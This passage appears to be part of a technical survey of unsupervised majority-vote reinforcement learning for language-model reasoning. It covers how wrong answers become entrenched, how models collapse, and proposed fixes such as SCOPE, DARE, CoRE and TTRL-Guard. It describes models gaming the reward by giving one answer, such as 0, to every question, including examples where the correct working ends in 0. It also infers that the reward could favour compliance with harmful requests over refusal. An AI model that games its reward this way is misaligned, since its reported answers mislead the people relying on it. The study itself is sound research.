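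## How continued training entrenches answers and can collapse

Most of the gains from imperfect labels appeared early in training. As training continues, the model gives the majority answer to each question more and more often, whether or not that answer is right, until it hardly gives any other. In long runs on large sets of questions, it can also start giving the same answer to every question, which earns the full reward but ruins its accuracy. Entrenchment follows almost directly from the reward, while collapse onto one shared answer depends on the model, the questions and the length of training.

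### How quickly the majority answer takes over

The formula that showed how little the drift penalty restrains a model, from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, also describes this entrenchment. If the majority answer's probability rises from p to p*, and β is the penalty's coefficient, the formula can be written in terms of odds as

p*/(1 − p*) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

A full update, meaning training until the policy is optimal for the current rewards, therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1 this factor is about 2.72. An answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 then develops like this:

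| Full updates | Odds | Majority answer | All other answers | Others, relative to previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The calculation is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. If it is right, pass@1 on this question rises from 40% to 93% in three updates. If the correct answer is instead one that starts at 35%, pass@1 falls from 35% to 4%.

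Each row uses the model from the previous row as its reference model. Ordinary training keeps the original model as the reference, so with β = 1, p would stop at 0.64 however long training ran. In practice, the choice of reference makes little difference, because the usual penalties are too weak to keep p noticeably below 1.

He et al. turn the calculation into a theorem. They assume that the majority answer to the question never changes and that every update raises its probability, p. They conclude p converges to 1, so solutions with any other answer disappear. Solutions that reach the majority answer keep their relative probabilities. If a sound argument for that answer was half as likely as a lucky guess at the start, it is still half as likely at the end.

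The theorem also states a rate: the probability of all other answers shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step, or 0.37 at β = 1. This doesn't follow from the assumptions. As the last column of the table shows, even full updates only approach that factor as p nears 1. Real training also takes one small step before it draws new samples. If each step covers a fraction η of the distance to the optimum, the factor near p = 1 is

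1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

With β = 1 and η = 0.1 the factor is 0.94, so the other answers take about 35 steps to become ten times rarer, compared with two or three full updates. With the weak penalties used in practice, the factor is almost exactly 1 − η, so the speed depends on the step size and very little on β. The stated rate requires η = 1, a condition that does appear in the proof in the appendix.

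Convergence also requires an assumption that the theorem doesn't state, since a probability can rise at every step and still level off at, say, 0.70. The proof rules this out by assuming that η never falls below a fixed minimum. That assumption may not hold with GRPO, which produces no update from a unanimous group, because unanimous groups become common as p rises.

### When the majority can still change

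The most important assumption is that the majority never changes. He and colleagues argue that, with enough rollouts, the vote picks the model's most probable answer, and training then makes that answer even more probable. With fewer rollouts, the vote can pick a less probable answer if the probabilities are close. On question B in the earlier example, a vote over 16 rollouts picked the correct answer about a third of the time, although a wrong answer was more probable.

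When two answers are about equally likely, the early votes can decide which one takes over. Suppose each has a probability of 0.45, and one full update at β = 1 rewards the first. Its probability rises to 0.69 and the other's falls to 0.25. The other answer would then win a 16-sample vote only about 2% of the time. Real steps are smaller, so several votes would have to go the same way to produce this shift, but each win makes the next one more likely.

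To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on one MATH-500 problem at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step, which removes nearly all the noise from the vote. They did this for four problems. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the rollouts grew as follows:

| Problem | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.7% | 39.4% | 91.1% | 99.8% |
| B | 6.6% | 18.5% | 79.9% | 99.0% |
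| C | 15.1% | 39.8% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| D | 11.3% | 33.9% | 84.3% | 98.5% |

On problem B, the votes were so scattered that an answer with less than 7% of them had a small lead. That lead was enough for the answer to get almost all the votes within 50 training steps.

With only eight rollouts, some answers did change. In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained separately on each of 25 problems, with the model's confidence in a solution as the reward instead of a vote. At temperature 0, the model's answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its initial answer.

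The theorem does not predict a collapse in accuracy. If it held for every question in a benchmark, pass@1 would end up equal to the share of questions whose majority answer was right at the start. That share is usually higher than the untrained model's pass@1, because a vote usually beats a single solution. For accuracy to fall towards zero, correct majority answers have to become wrong, and the theorem assumes that they don't. He and colleagues attribute collapse to sharpening a model whose confidence doesn't match its correctness, but they prove only that answers become entrenched.

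The reward calculation does not require mathematical answers. If harmful requests entered the stream of unlabeled questions, it would reinforce the most common answer that the parser could extract. A refusal usually has no final answer to extract, so it would get no votes, and a model that nearly always refuses could be rewarded for the few samples in which it complied. This is only an inference from the reward rule and does not establish how large the effect would be.

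### Trained questions that got worse

Lin and colleagues followed individual questions through TTRL, using three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. For each question they compared the share of correct solutions at the start, averaged over the first three checkpoints, with the share at the end, averaged over the last five. They then sorted the questions into six groups:

| Group | Correct at the start | Correct at the end |
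|---|---|---|
| Stably right | At least 70% | At least 60% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | More than 20 points lower |
| Learned | Below 15% | At least 50% |
| Marginally degraded | 15% to 70% | More than 15 points lower |
| Marginally stable | 15% to 70% | Higher, or at most 15 points lower |
| Always wrong | Below 15% | Below 50% |

Across all three models and both benchmarks, 21.6% of the questions degraded, compared with the 44.5% that were stably right and the 0.7% that were learned. Degraded questions outnumbered learned ones by 31 to one. The definitions favour this result somewhat, because a question that falls from 60% to 39% counts as degraded, while one that rises from 20% to 90% counts only as marginally stable. (The groups also overlap, since a fall from 90% to 65% counts as both stably right and degraded.) But hardly any questions on MATH-500 were marginally stable, so the definitions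 can't explain much of the imbalance there.

The differences between models matter more. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Model | Stably right | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.8% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The Llama model's 53.8% represents 269 of the roughly 343 degraded cases in the whole study. Without that one combination of model and benchmark, about 7% of the cases are degraded, and degraded cases outnumber learned ones by about seven to one. Qwen3-4B already solved most of the problems reliably, so the votes mainly reinforced correct answers. Even the Llama model had a far smaller share of degraded questions on other benchmarks, with 12.0% on AMC and 3.3% on AIME 2024.

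The Llama result on MATH-500 is also hard to reconcile with the rise in accuracy from 43.9% to 52.1% that Lin and colleagues report for the same model. The degraded questions lost 63 points on average, so they can't have averaged more than 37% correct at the end. Even if every other group finished at the highest value its definition allows, overall accuracy would be about 45%. The reported score may come from an earlier checkpoint, or the two results may use different measures.

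In their study of pseudo-label reliability, Wang and colleagues got a better result when they ran TTRL with the same Llama model on the same benchmark. The score rose from 40.3% before training to 57.4% at the end. On MATH-500, the trained model solved about 90% of the problems that its majority vote had solved before training, and some others as well. Mini-batch size may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Lin and colleagues used a size of 1, while Wang and colleagues used 4, and very small mini-batches are known to make training break down sooner. Wrong answers can clearly become entrenched on the questions a model trains on, but losing half of a benchmark doesn't seem typical, even for this model.

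### The flip rate

An answer key would reveal these losses, but trainers use majority votes because they don't have one. Lin and colleagues therefore propose a warning sign that uses only the model's own answers. A question's flip rate is the share of the last five steps at which its majority answer changed. If the majority answers to the Mrs. Lim problem at six successive steps are $616, $700, $700, $616, $616 and $616, the answer changed at two of the last five steps, so the flip rate is 40%. For a set of questions, the flip rate at a given step is the share whose majority answer differs from the one at the previous step.

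In these runs, the flip rate peaked while the votes were still contested, then dropped as the model settled on its answers, and accuracy fell only later. With the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of the samples while flips were frequent and in 3.3% after they had stopped. Among the questions that ended up degraded or always wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none in the final third of training.

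They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the correct-answer extinction window. It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the AIME questions. Questions that had degraded rarely recovered. This may be because, as in the two-answer example above, whenever the wrong answer wins, the update makes the correct one less likely to win the next vote.

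The flip rate also falls when questions settle on the right answer, so a drop isn't necessarily a bad sign. A trainer can use the flip rate to tell when labels are becoming fixed, as the TTRL-Guard method does, but not to tell which labels are wrong.

### Why held-out questions can still improve

The degraded questions seem to conflict with Wilson, Huang and Huang's finding that 13 of 66 wrong majority answers on held-out problems became right. Both results can be true because training affects a question differently in the two experiments.

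Held-out questions aren't voted on during training, so the model's answers to them change only through what it learns from other questions. In the early steps, that learning pointed in almost the same direction as training with gold labels. A trained question also produces its own update at every pass, which pushes the model towards whatever answer is currently most common. If that answer is wrong, this update counteracts the help from other questions.

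The balance depends on the batch size and the length of training. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per step and examined 20 steps, so training on a question had very little effect on the model's answer to it, and few questions came up twice. Lin and colleagues used eight questions per step and made 30 passes through MATH-500, or about 1,900 steps. In Wilson and colleagues' measurements, a question's own update also mattered most for the Llama model.

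Wang and colleagues saw both effects within single runs. Their models learned to solve some problems that the original majority vote had got wrong, but failed on others it had got right. They suggest that the new solutions came from reasoning shared between related problems, and that the losses came from repeated training on wrong majorities.

### When every question gets the same answer

In a collapse, errors spread far beyond the questions whose majority answers were wrong at the start. When Shafayat and colleagues ran SRT on DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps. The model had seen about half of the problems by then, so the decline didn't depend on repeating them. On MATH, a similar collapse came only after more than two passes through the data, or over 1,500 steps.

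When accuracy dropped, the reward and the model's divergence from its starting point suddenly jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the responses and found essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

This behavior is optimal under the reward. If all 32 rollouts for a question end in the same answer, each gets a reward of 1, even if every other question gets that answer too. A model that answers 0 to everything therefore gets the same average reward as a model that always answers correctly. The drift penalty should be smaller for the correct model if it is closer to the original, but with SRT's coefficient of 0.001, even a divergence of 10 would reduce the reward by only 0.01.

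Models may also reach unanimity more easily by giving a fixed answer than by solving the problem. A model that works through a hard problem makes different mistakes in different samples, so its answers scatter. Training can remove the scatter by making the model better at mathematics or by making its answers independent of its working. Once a default answer such as 0 wins the vote on some hard questions, the updates make it more likely on others, where it can start to win as well. Errors that were initially unrelated then all push the model in the same direction, so larger batches stop helping. This account is an interpretation, but it fits the separate runs in which models came to answer 0 or 1 to nearly every question.

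The account also implies that labels that change with the model are riskier than wrong labels that stay fixed. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues replaced some of the gold labels for 2,048 questions with the model's most frequent wrong answer and kept them fixed throughout training. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced, although Llama models deteriorated at 50%. But the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed when it was trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards, where the labels could change. The comparison isn't exact, because the runs with fixed labels still had 30% gold labels to learn from.

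Training on fixed labels can also lead to collapse. In an extreme test, He and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 1,024 questions once, then made 1,024 updates using only those solutions and their majority labels. Agreement reached 100%, while accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero.

### Collapse in other models and subjects

He et al. reproduced the rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with gold labels on the same three benchmarks. Then accuracy and reward accuracy declined while the reward kept rising. Even when they combined the settings that had kept training stable longest, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. The collapse is therefore probably not due to an unlucky choice of settings, at least for this model.

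The majority vote was among the more durable of the five label-free rewards tested. It deteriorated gradually, as did a reward for self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from uniform. A reward for the total probability of a solution led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards based on low entropy led to repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

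In the longer runs by Rahman and colleagues, which used majority votes over 16 responses and 1,024 training questions, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made lasting gains. In other models, reward and accuracy diverged. On science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward rose sharply, and its accuracy then fell. On mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy declined while its reward rose.

The paper includes two responses that Qwen2.5-3B gave after 846 training steps on science questions. One question asks how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly works out 0.2 moles at 342 grams per mole, or 68.4 grams, but then gives 0 as its final answer. The other question asks for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed. The model correctly derives τ₀/k, but again answers 0. Both responses earned the full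 reward because all the other rollouts also gave 0 as their final answer.

In these examples the model could still do the science but had stopped using the result, whereas the collapsed SRT model produced random text before its answer. A drop in benchmark accuracy therefore doesn't show how much ability a model has lost. The examples also suggest stopping training if unrelated questions increasingly get the same final answer, a check that needs little compute and no answer key. Agreement among answers to the same question can't be used as a warning sign, because it also rises when training is going well.

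### Why small sets of questions usually avoid collapse

He et al. studied the effect of dataset size by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO, ranging from 32 to 16,384 questions. Every run had 600 steps with 32 questions per step, so a run on the smallest subset used each question 600 times, while a run on the largest used most questions once or twice. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions, the runs with 32 questions never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

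When training used only the 40 AMC problems from 2023, accuracy rose and then stayed level, both on those problems and on AIME 2024, whereas with all of DAPO it rose and then fell, as before.

He et al. attribute this to a small set having less effect on the model's general behavior. Their experiments don't rule out a simpler possible explanation. With 32 questions, the rollouts soon agree on every one, so the advantages become zero and training practically stops. A larger set keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts disagree, so the updates continue and the model can keep drifting towards a shared answer.

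Size is clearly not the only factor. MATH-500 is almost as large as the subset that always collapsed, yet many TTRL runs on it have succeeded, probably because its majority labels are more often right. Wang and colleagues provide a useful comparison with a larger test set, the 1,351 mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. These are the scores before TTRL and at the end of it:

| Model | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
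|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.7 → 62.3 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5 → 70.9 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.0 → 79.5 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.2 → 77.9 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.3 → 57.4 | 43.5 → collapsed |

All five models improved on MATH-500, but three of them got worse on MMLU-Pro, the larger set. The two that improved on both had the highest starting scores. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that always chose the same letter would score around 10%, close to the final score of the smallest Qwen model. That may be a coincidence, and Wang and colleagues don't report which letters the model chose. Besides being larger, MMLU-Pro had longer training runs (about 3,400 steps, compared with about 600 for MATH-500), and its multiple-choice format concentrates errors on a few options.

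A small set mainly protects the model's performance on other questions and doesn't prevent wrong answers from becoming entrenched in the set itself. In Wang and colleagues' AIME 2025 run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct came to agree on wrong labels and ended with an accuracy of zero after 240 passes. They count this as a collapse, along with the Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct run on the same benchmark. But the Qwen model had started at 0.8%, or a quarter of a question, so its accuracy could barely fall. The more important change was in its confidence. Before training, a user could have seen from its scattered answers that it couldn't solve these problems, but afterwards it gave the same wrong answers nearly every time.

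### How long a model lasts before it collapses

Because models collapse at very different times, He and colleagues propose using the timing to judge whether a model is a good starting point for reinforcement learning. They define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. Accuracy can fall this low only if the model's answers to each question almost all agree on a wrong one, because a wrong answer that differs from the majority correctly receives no reward.

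The first comparison used models trained on DAPO. The reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B approached zero by step 200, while that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B stayed above 80% throughout. The base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, but a version fine-tuned on worked examples improved at first and collapsed later. He and colleagues attribute these differences to fine-tuning. This is uncertain for the Qwen pair, because DeepSeek built its model on the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rather than on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

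They then measured the Model Collapse Step of seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 when trained for one pass through DAPO with gold labels. The collapse step predicted these gains at least as well as the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, a common measure of how much a model could improve.

The test can be quick, because settings that speed up collapse largely preserve the ranking of the models. With a mini-batch size of 1 and eight rollouts, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. These runs used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for the seven training runs with gold labels.

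Those step counts fall into two clusters, with three models at 22 steps or fewer and four at 112 or more. A strong correlation could therefore come mostly from the gap between the clusters, and seven models are too few to show whether the order within each cluster is meaningful. The gains also come from a benchmark with only 30 questions. He and colleagues say the measure requires no gold labels, but they define it using reward accuracy, which compares the majority reward with the gold reward and so requires them. A signal based only on the model's answers might work equally well, but they didn't test one.

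Rahman and colleagues provide better evidence that the starting model matters, because they varied it deliberately. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final written solutions. In some runs, they first trained it on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Majority-vote training then improved the models fine-tuned on full reasoning traces, and the extra text made the gains larger. The models fine-tuned only on final solutions did not improve substantially, even with the extra text.

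They link the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answer. With gold labels on just eight mathematics questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct nearly reached its maximum reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. But the Llama model's reasoning often didn't lead to the answers it gave. Such a model can change its answer without changing its reasoning, so it may find a shared answer sooner. The link is plausible, but the fine-tuning on reasoning traces also taught the model a good deal of mathematics, which alone would make its majority votes more accurate.

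## Changes to the vote, the reward and the training schedule

Plain majority voting counts every solution once, gives the same reward to every solution that matches the winner, and trains on every question until the run ends. Researchers have changed each of these rules to slow down how wrong answers become entrenched or to delay collapse. Most of these changes raise the average score by 1 to 5 points over plain voting. That is small compared with the gains from voting itself, and often no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method.

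### Weighting votes by confidence

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, weight each vote by how sure the model was while it wrote the solution. Their method, SCOPE, looks at the k most probable next tokens at each position t:

C_t = −(1/k) Σ_j log P_t(j)

A higher C_t means more confidence. For example, if the leading token has a probability of 0.96 and four others have 0.01 each, C_t is 3.7. If all five have 0.20, it is 1.6. SCOPE averages these values within each step of a solution and then across the steps. It adds up the results for each final answer, and the answer with the largest total becomes the label.

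In the altered Mrs. Lim example, three of eight solutions give the wrong answer, $700, and two give the right one, $616. If the wrong solutions have a confidence of 2.0 each and the right ones 3.2, the totals are 6.0 and 6.4, so the right answer wins despite having fewer votes. With 24 wrong solutions and 8 right ones, the right ones would need more than three times the average confidence of the wrong ones to win. And if the model misread the question with full confidence, weighting by confidence would increase the wrong answer's lead.

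SCOPE also splits the 64 solutions into subgroups and gives each subgroup its own label. For each subgroup, it draws 32 solutions at random from all 64, with replacement, and takes a weighted vote among them. When one answer has a clear lead, every subgroup gets the same label, but when the vote is close, the labels differ. If a wrong answer has 29 solutions, the right answer has 22 and all weights are equal, roughly a quarter of the subgroups get the right label. Some correct solutions then receive a reward that they would not get under plain voting. SCOPE picks the subgroup size automatically, by trading off agreement with the labels against their variety.

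Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, SCOPE beat plain TTRL by 4.4 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 4.0 on Qwen3-8B, 2.1 on Qwen3-1.7B and 1.8 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On MATH-500, however, the Llama model scored 1.3 points lower with SCOPE than with TTRL. Wang and colleagues report ± values for these scores, some as small as 0.01 points, but don't explain them. Each AIME test is scored on 480 samples, so one more correct sample raises the score by 0.2 points, and the ± values can hardly measure differences between training runs.

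The subgroups seem to matter more than the confidence weighting. On the two AIME tests, confidence weighting alone changed two models' scores by −0.5 to +1.2 points relative to plain voting, while subgroups with unweighted votes added 0.6 to 3.9 points. The full method raised label accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 25.4% to 30.7%, so most labels were still wrong.

### Swapping labels between two wordings

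Rewording a question may help when a misleading phrase leads most solutions to the same wrong answer. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have the model solve two versions of each question, the original and a rewording. The majority answer to each version becomes the label for solutions to the other. This helps only if the wording caused the error, since a model that misunderstands the underlying concept will probably make the same mistake on both versions.

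A second version keeps the original wording but takes the votes from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the model. After each step, the teacher's parameters become α times their old values plus (1 − α) times the current model's, and α rises during training so that the teacher changes less and less. A third version combines the two. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH problems with these results:

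| Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Vote on the other wording | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Teacher's vote | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Teacher's vote on the other wording | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |
| Gold | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |

The three versions beat the plain vote by an average of 1.7, 1.7 and 1.3 points. GSM8K deserves little weight because the untrained model scored only 27.8% on it, which is implausibly low for a model that solved 72.4% of MATH-500. The GSM8K results probably largely reflect formatting. Without GSM8K, the margins are 0.9 to 1.4 points. All three versions did slightly worse than the plain vote on AIME 2024.

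When Wang and colleagues ran the version with two wordings as a baseline for SCOPE, it scored 2.0 points below plain TTRL on Qwen3-1.7B and 5.7 points below on Qwen3-8B. The method may still be useful in long runs, since Zhang and colleagues designed it mainly to prevent collapse. Collapse is harder with this method but still possible, because a model that answers 0 to everything gives the same answer to both wordings.

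### Checking solutions by running code

Liao and colleagues use evidence from outside the vote. A second language model, the verifier, turns each solution into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the output matches the solution's final answer, the solution passes and gets ω votes instead of one:

ŷ = arg max_a Σ_i w_i · 1[a_i = a], with w_i = ω if solution i passes and 1 otherwise

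In their main setting for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ω is 5. Consider two variants of the Mrs. Lim problem, each with three solutions that share a wrong answer, two correct ones and three that scatter. In one variant, the three wrong solutions set the problem up correctly but multiply 176 by 3.50 and get $606. In the other, they forget the leftover milk and get $700. Suppose that the verifier translates every solution's steps faithfully:

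| Shared mistake | Weighted votes for the wrong answer | Weighted votes for $616 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication slip ($606) | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Right |
| Forgotten milk ($700) | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Wrong |

The interpreter detects the arithmetic error because 176 × 3.50 is 616. It can't detect the forgotten milk, because 200 × 3.50 is 700. The verifier also receives the question and might write a correct program of its own, but then the correction depends on the verifier's ability to set up the problem rather than on the interpreter.

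Code execution beat plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, with average margins of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. Only three of the margins are larger than the standard deviation between runs (the larger of the two reported for each pair). Chance is unlikely to explain wins in all 15 combinations, but Liao and colleagues took some of the plain-voting scores from the original TTRL paper, so a difference in setup could have biased several comparisons in the same direction.

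The checks are unreliable. The verifier judged 73% to 75% of solutions correctly, but fewer than 40% of the solutions it passed were right. Most solutions to questions this hard are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would also be correct most of the time. Because the checks are unreliable, a moderate ω worked better than discarding every solution that failed.

Some of the gain may come from the second model rather than the checking. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B acted as its own verifier, it scored 16.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% with plain voting and 20.8% with the separate verifier. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of their gains when they checked themselves. The separate verifier scores only 1.7% on AIME, so it can't have passed on much mathematics, but it was better at writing code.

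The untrained model's vote is again hard to beat. A 16-sample vote by the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with the same code checks, scored 20.8% on AIME 2024 and 51.5% on AMC. Single solutions from the trained model scored 20.8% and 50.9%. They beat the vote only on MATH-500, where they scored 74.6% and the vote scored 65.5%.

Outside evidence made far more difference on the puzzles about speakers who always lie or always tell the truth. Plain TTRL had ended at 48.6% accuracy, below the untrained model. Accuracy reached 78.5% when the verifier translated each solution into logical constraints for Z3, a program that checks whether constraints can all hold at once. Z3 can solve such puzzles by itself once someone has translated them, so the reward was close to an answer key, which makes this a fairly easy case.

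### Rewarding more than the winning answer

All of these methods still give a solution either the full reward or nothing. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, instead reward each answer according to its share of the solutions. Their method, DARE, divides the number of solutions n(a) that reach answer a by their average uncertainty u(a), measured by token entropy, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

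p(a) = [n(a)/u(a)] / Σ_b [n(b)/u(b)]

DARE then adds a bonus for rare answers with low uncertainty, so that with M solutions the reward is

r(a) = p(a) + α(1 − n(a)/M)(1 − u(a))

It also drops answers whose p(a) is below a threshold and recalculates the rest.

With equal uncertainty and no bonus, the eight solutions in the altered Mrs. Lim example get rewards of 0.375 for $700, 0.25 for $616 and 0.125 for each of the other three answers. The average reward is 0.25, so the two correct solutions ($616) get a GRPO advantage of zero, compared with −0.77 under plain voting. DARE therefore no longer directly lowers the probability of the correct solutions, but it doesn't raise it either, and the wrong majority still gets an advantage of +1.15.

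If all answers are equally uncertain, adding the bonus changes nothing, because it only shrinks the gaps between rewards and GRPO cancels this when it divides by the standard deviation. A minority answer benefits only if the model was more certain about it than about the others. SCOPE's weights depend on the same condition.

DARE beat plain TTRL by an average of 2.6 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 2.0 points on Qwen3-1.7B across three mathematics benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The margins on MATH-500 were only 0.6 and 1.4 points. Du and colleagues don't report the variation between seeds for these results.

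The gradient measurements in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* suggest that a softer reward can help on a question with a wrong majority while making the overall update slightly worse. Wilson and colleagues tested a vote that picks one solution at random and uses its answer as the label. On average, this rewards each answer in proportion to its frequency, as DARE does before its adjustments. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the resulting update had a corrected cosine of 0.961 with the gold update, compared with 0.997 for the plain vote. A vote weighted by self-certainty reached 0.975 and gave 23.3% of solutions the wrong reward, against 7.5% for the plain vote. Both alternatives favour a particular kind of answer on every question, so their errors add up across a batch. The differences are small, and they come from the start of training, before wrong majorities have had time to become entrenched.

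### Solutions as a graph

CoRE, by Mehrish and Vascon, looks at how solutions relate to one another. It links two solutions only if they have the same final answer, and the link is stronger if their wording is similar and the model gave both a high probability. Every solution starts with an equal share x_i of the total weight. The method then repeats the update

x_i ← x_i (Wx)_i / (xᵀWx)

where W holds the strengths of the links. Solutions with strong links to other well-supported solutions gain weight, and the rest lose it. The answer with the most weight at the end becomes the label. Solutions that reach it earn between 0 and 1, depending on how strongly they connect to the final group.

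Mehrish and Vascon derive when a correct minority can win. If n correct solutions with links of strength c compete with m wrong ones with links of strength c_w, and the model's confidence plays no part, the correct answer wins only if

c > c_w (m − 1)/(n − 1)

For 8 correct solutions against 24 wrong ones, the correct links must be 23/7, or about 3.3, times as strong. Similar wording can't make them that strong, because with the paper's settings the link between two solutions with the same answer ranges from 0.55 to 1, which limits the ratio to about 1.8. Even two correct solutions against three wrong ones would need a ratio of 2, which is above that limit.

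Higher confidence in the correct solutions has to make up the difference. A gap of δ in average log-probability per token multiplies the threshold by e^(−δ/τ), where τ is 0.25. The gap Mehrish and Vascon measured multiplies the threshold by 0.29, which lowers it from 3.3 to about 0.95. The correct minority of eight could then win with links no stronger than the majority's. However, a simple vote with the same confidence weights would also let the minority win, since each correct solution would count as much as about 3.4 wrong ones. The theory therefore doesn't clearly explain why the graph is needed.

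Across seven models and six test sets, CoRE gained an average of 21.7 points over the untrained models, compared with 20.4 for plain voting. Confidence-weighted voting without the graph gained about 20.5 points, and the graph without confidence gained about 19.5. CoRE beat plain voting in 27 of the 42 comparisons, tied in 2 and lost in 13.

CoRE's wins came mostly on hard questions. When the models trained on only the level 4 or level 5 problems of MATH-500, CoRE won 13 of 14 comparisons, but on the full benchmark it trailed the plain vote for six of the seven models. Mehrish and Vascon used three seeds, which is better practice than most. But some of the standard deviations they report are identical for two models under all four reward rules, so at least some are probably copying errors.

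### Four methods on the same model

Four of these groups trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested it on the same three benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison. The figures are points gained over each group's own score for plain voting:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | +6.0 | +2.3 | +4.3 |
| Code execution | +5.0 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| DARE | +4.0 | +2.9 | +0.6 |
| CoRE | −1.1 | +1.6 | +5.3 |

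The differences in the AIME column are mostly noise. In Mehrish and Vascon's runs, plain voting on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 5.5 points between seeds, about as large as the best margin in the table. It averaged 20.0%, compared with 19.8% for DARE and 20.8% for code execution, so using their plain-voting result as the baseline would erase most of the gain. The MATH-500 margins are more convincing because they are larger and plain voting varied by only 0.7 points there.

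### Stopping early and training on easier questions

Changes to the training schedule don't alter the vote, only how long the model trains or on what data. The simplest is to stop training before accuracy falls. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, accuracy on several held-out test sets peaked at almost the same training step, and a validation set of 1% of DAPO, about 170 labeled problems, was enough to find it. That is too few to choose between neighbouring checkpoints, but far fewer are enough to detect a collapse. Early stopping preserves the peak accuracy but doesn't raise it, so on DAPO the model still falls well short of one trained on gold labels.

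Shafayat and colleagues also tried to raise the peak accuracy by training on the easiest third of DAPO. They selected these questions either by the untrained model's pass rate, which requires gold labels, or by the vote share of its majority answer, which doesn't. Both methods delayed the collapse, and accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data. With about 5,800 questions and 16 per step, three passes take nearly 1,100 steps, whereas training on all of DAPO peaked after 400 to 600. The final accuracy was comparable to training with gold labels on the full dataset.

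This may be the best result for any change in this section, because it needs no labels and closes most of the gap to gold-label training. But it comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improves under almost any reward. It also conflicts with SeRL and R-Zero, which discard the questions with the strongest agreement because they give little training signal. Questions with high agreement leave less to learn but are more likely to have correct labels, which probably matters more when a run is heading for collapse.

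### Slowing down or skipping risky questions

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes TTRL-Guard, which adjusts training question by question. It uses the flip rate F, the share of recent steps at which the majority answer changed, and makes three changes:

- **Smaller updates.** It multiplies a question's update by 1 − λF, where λ is a constant, with further cuts if agreement is high while the answer is still changing, or if the answer has never faced competition.
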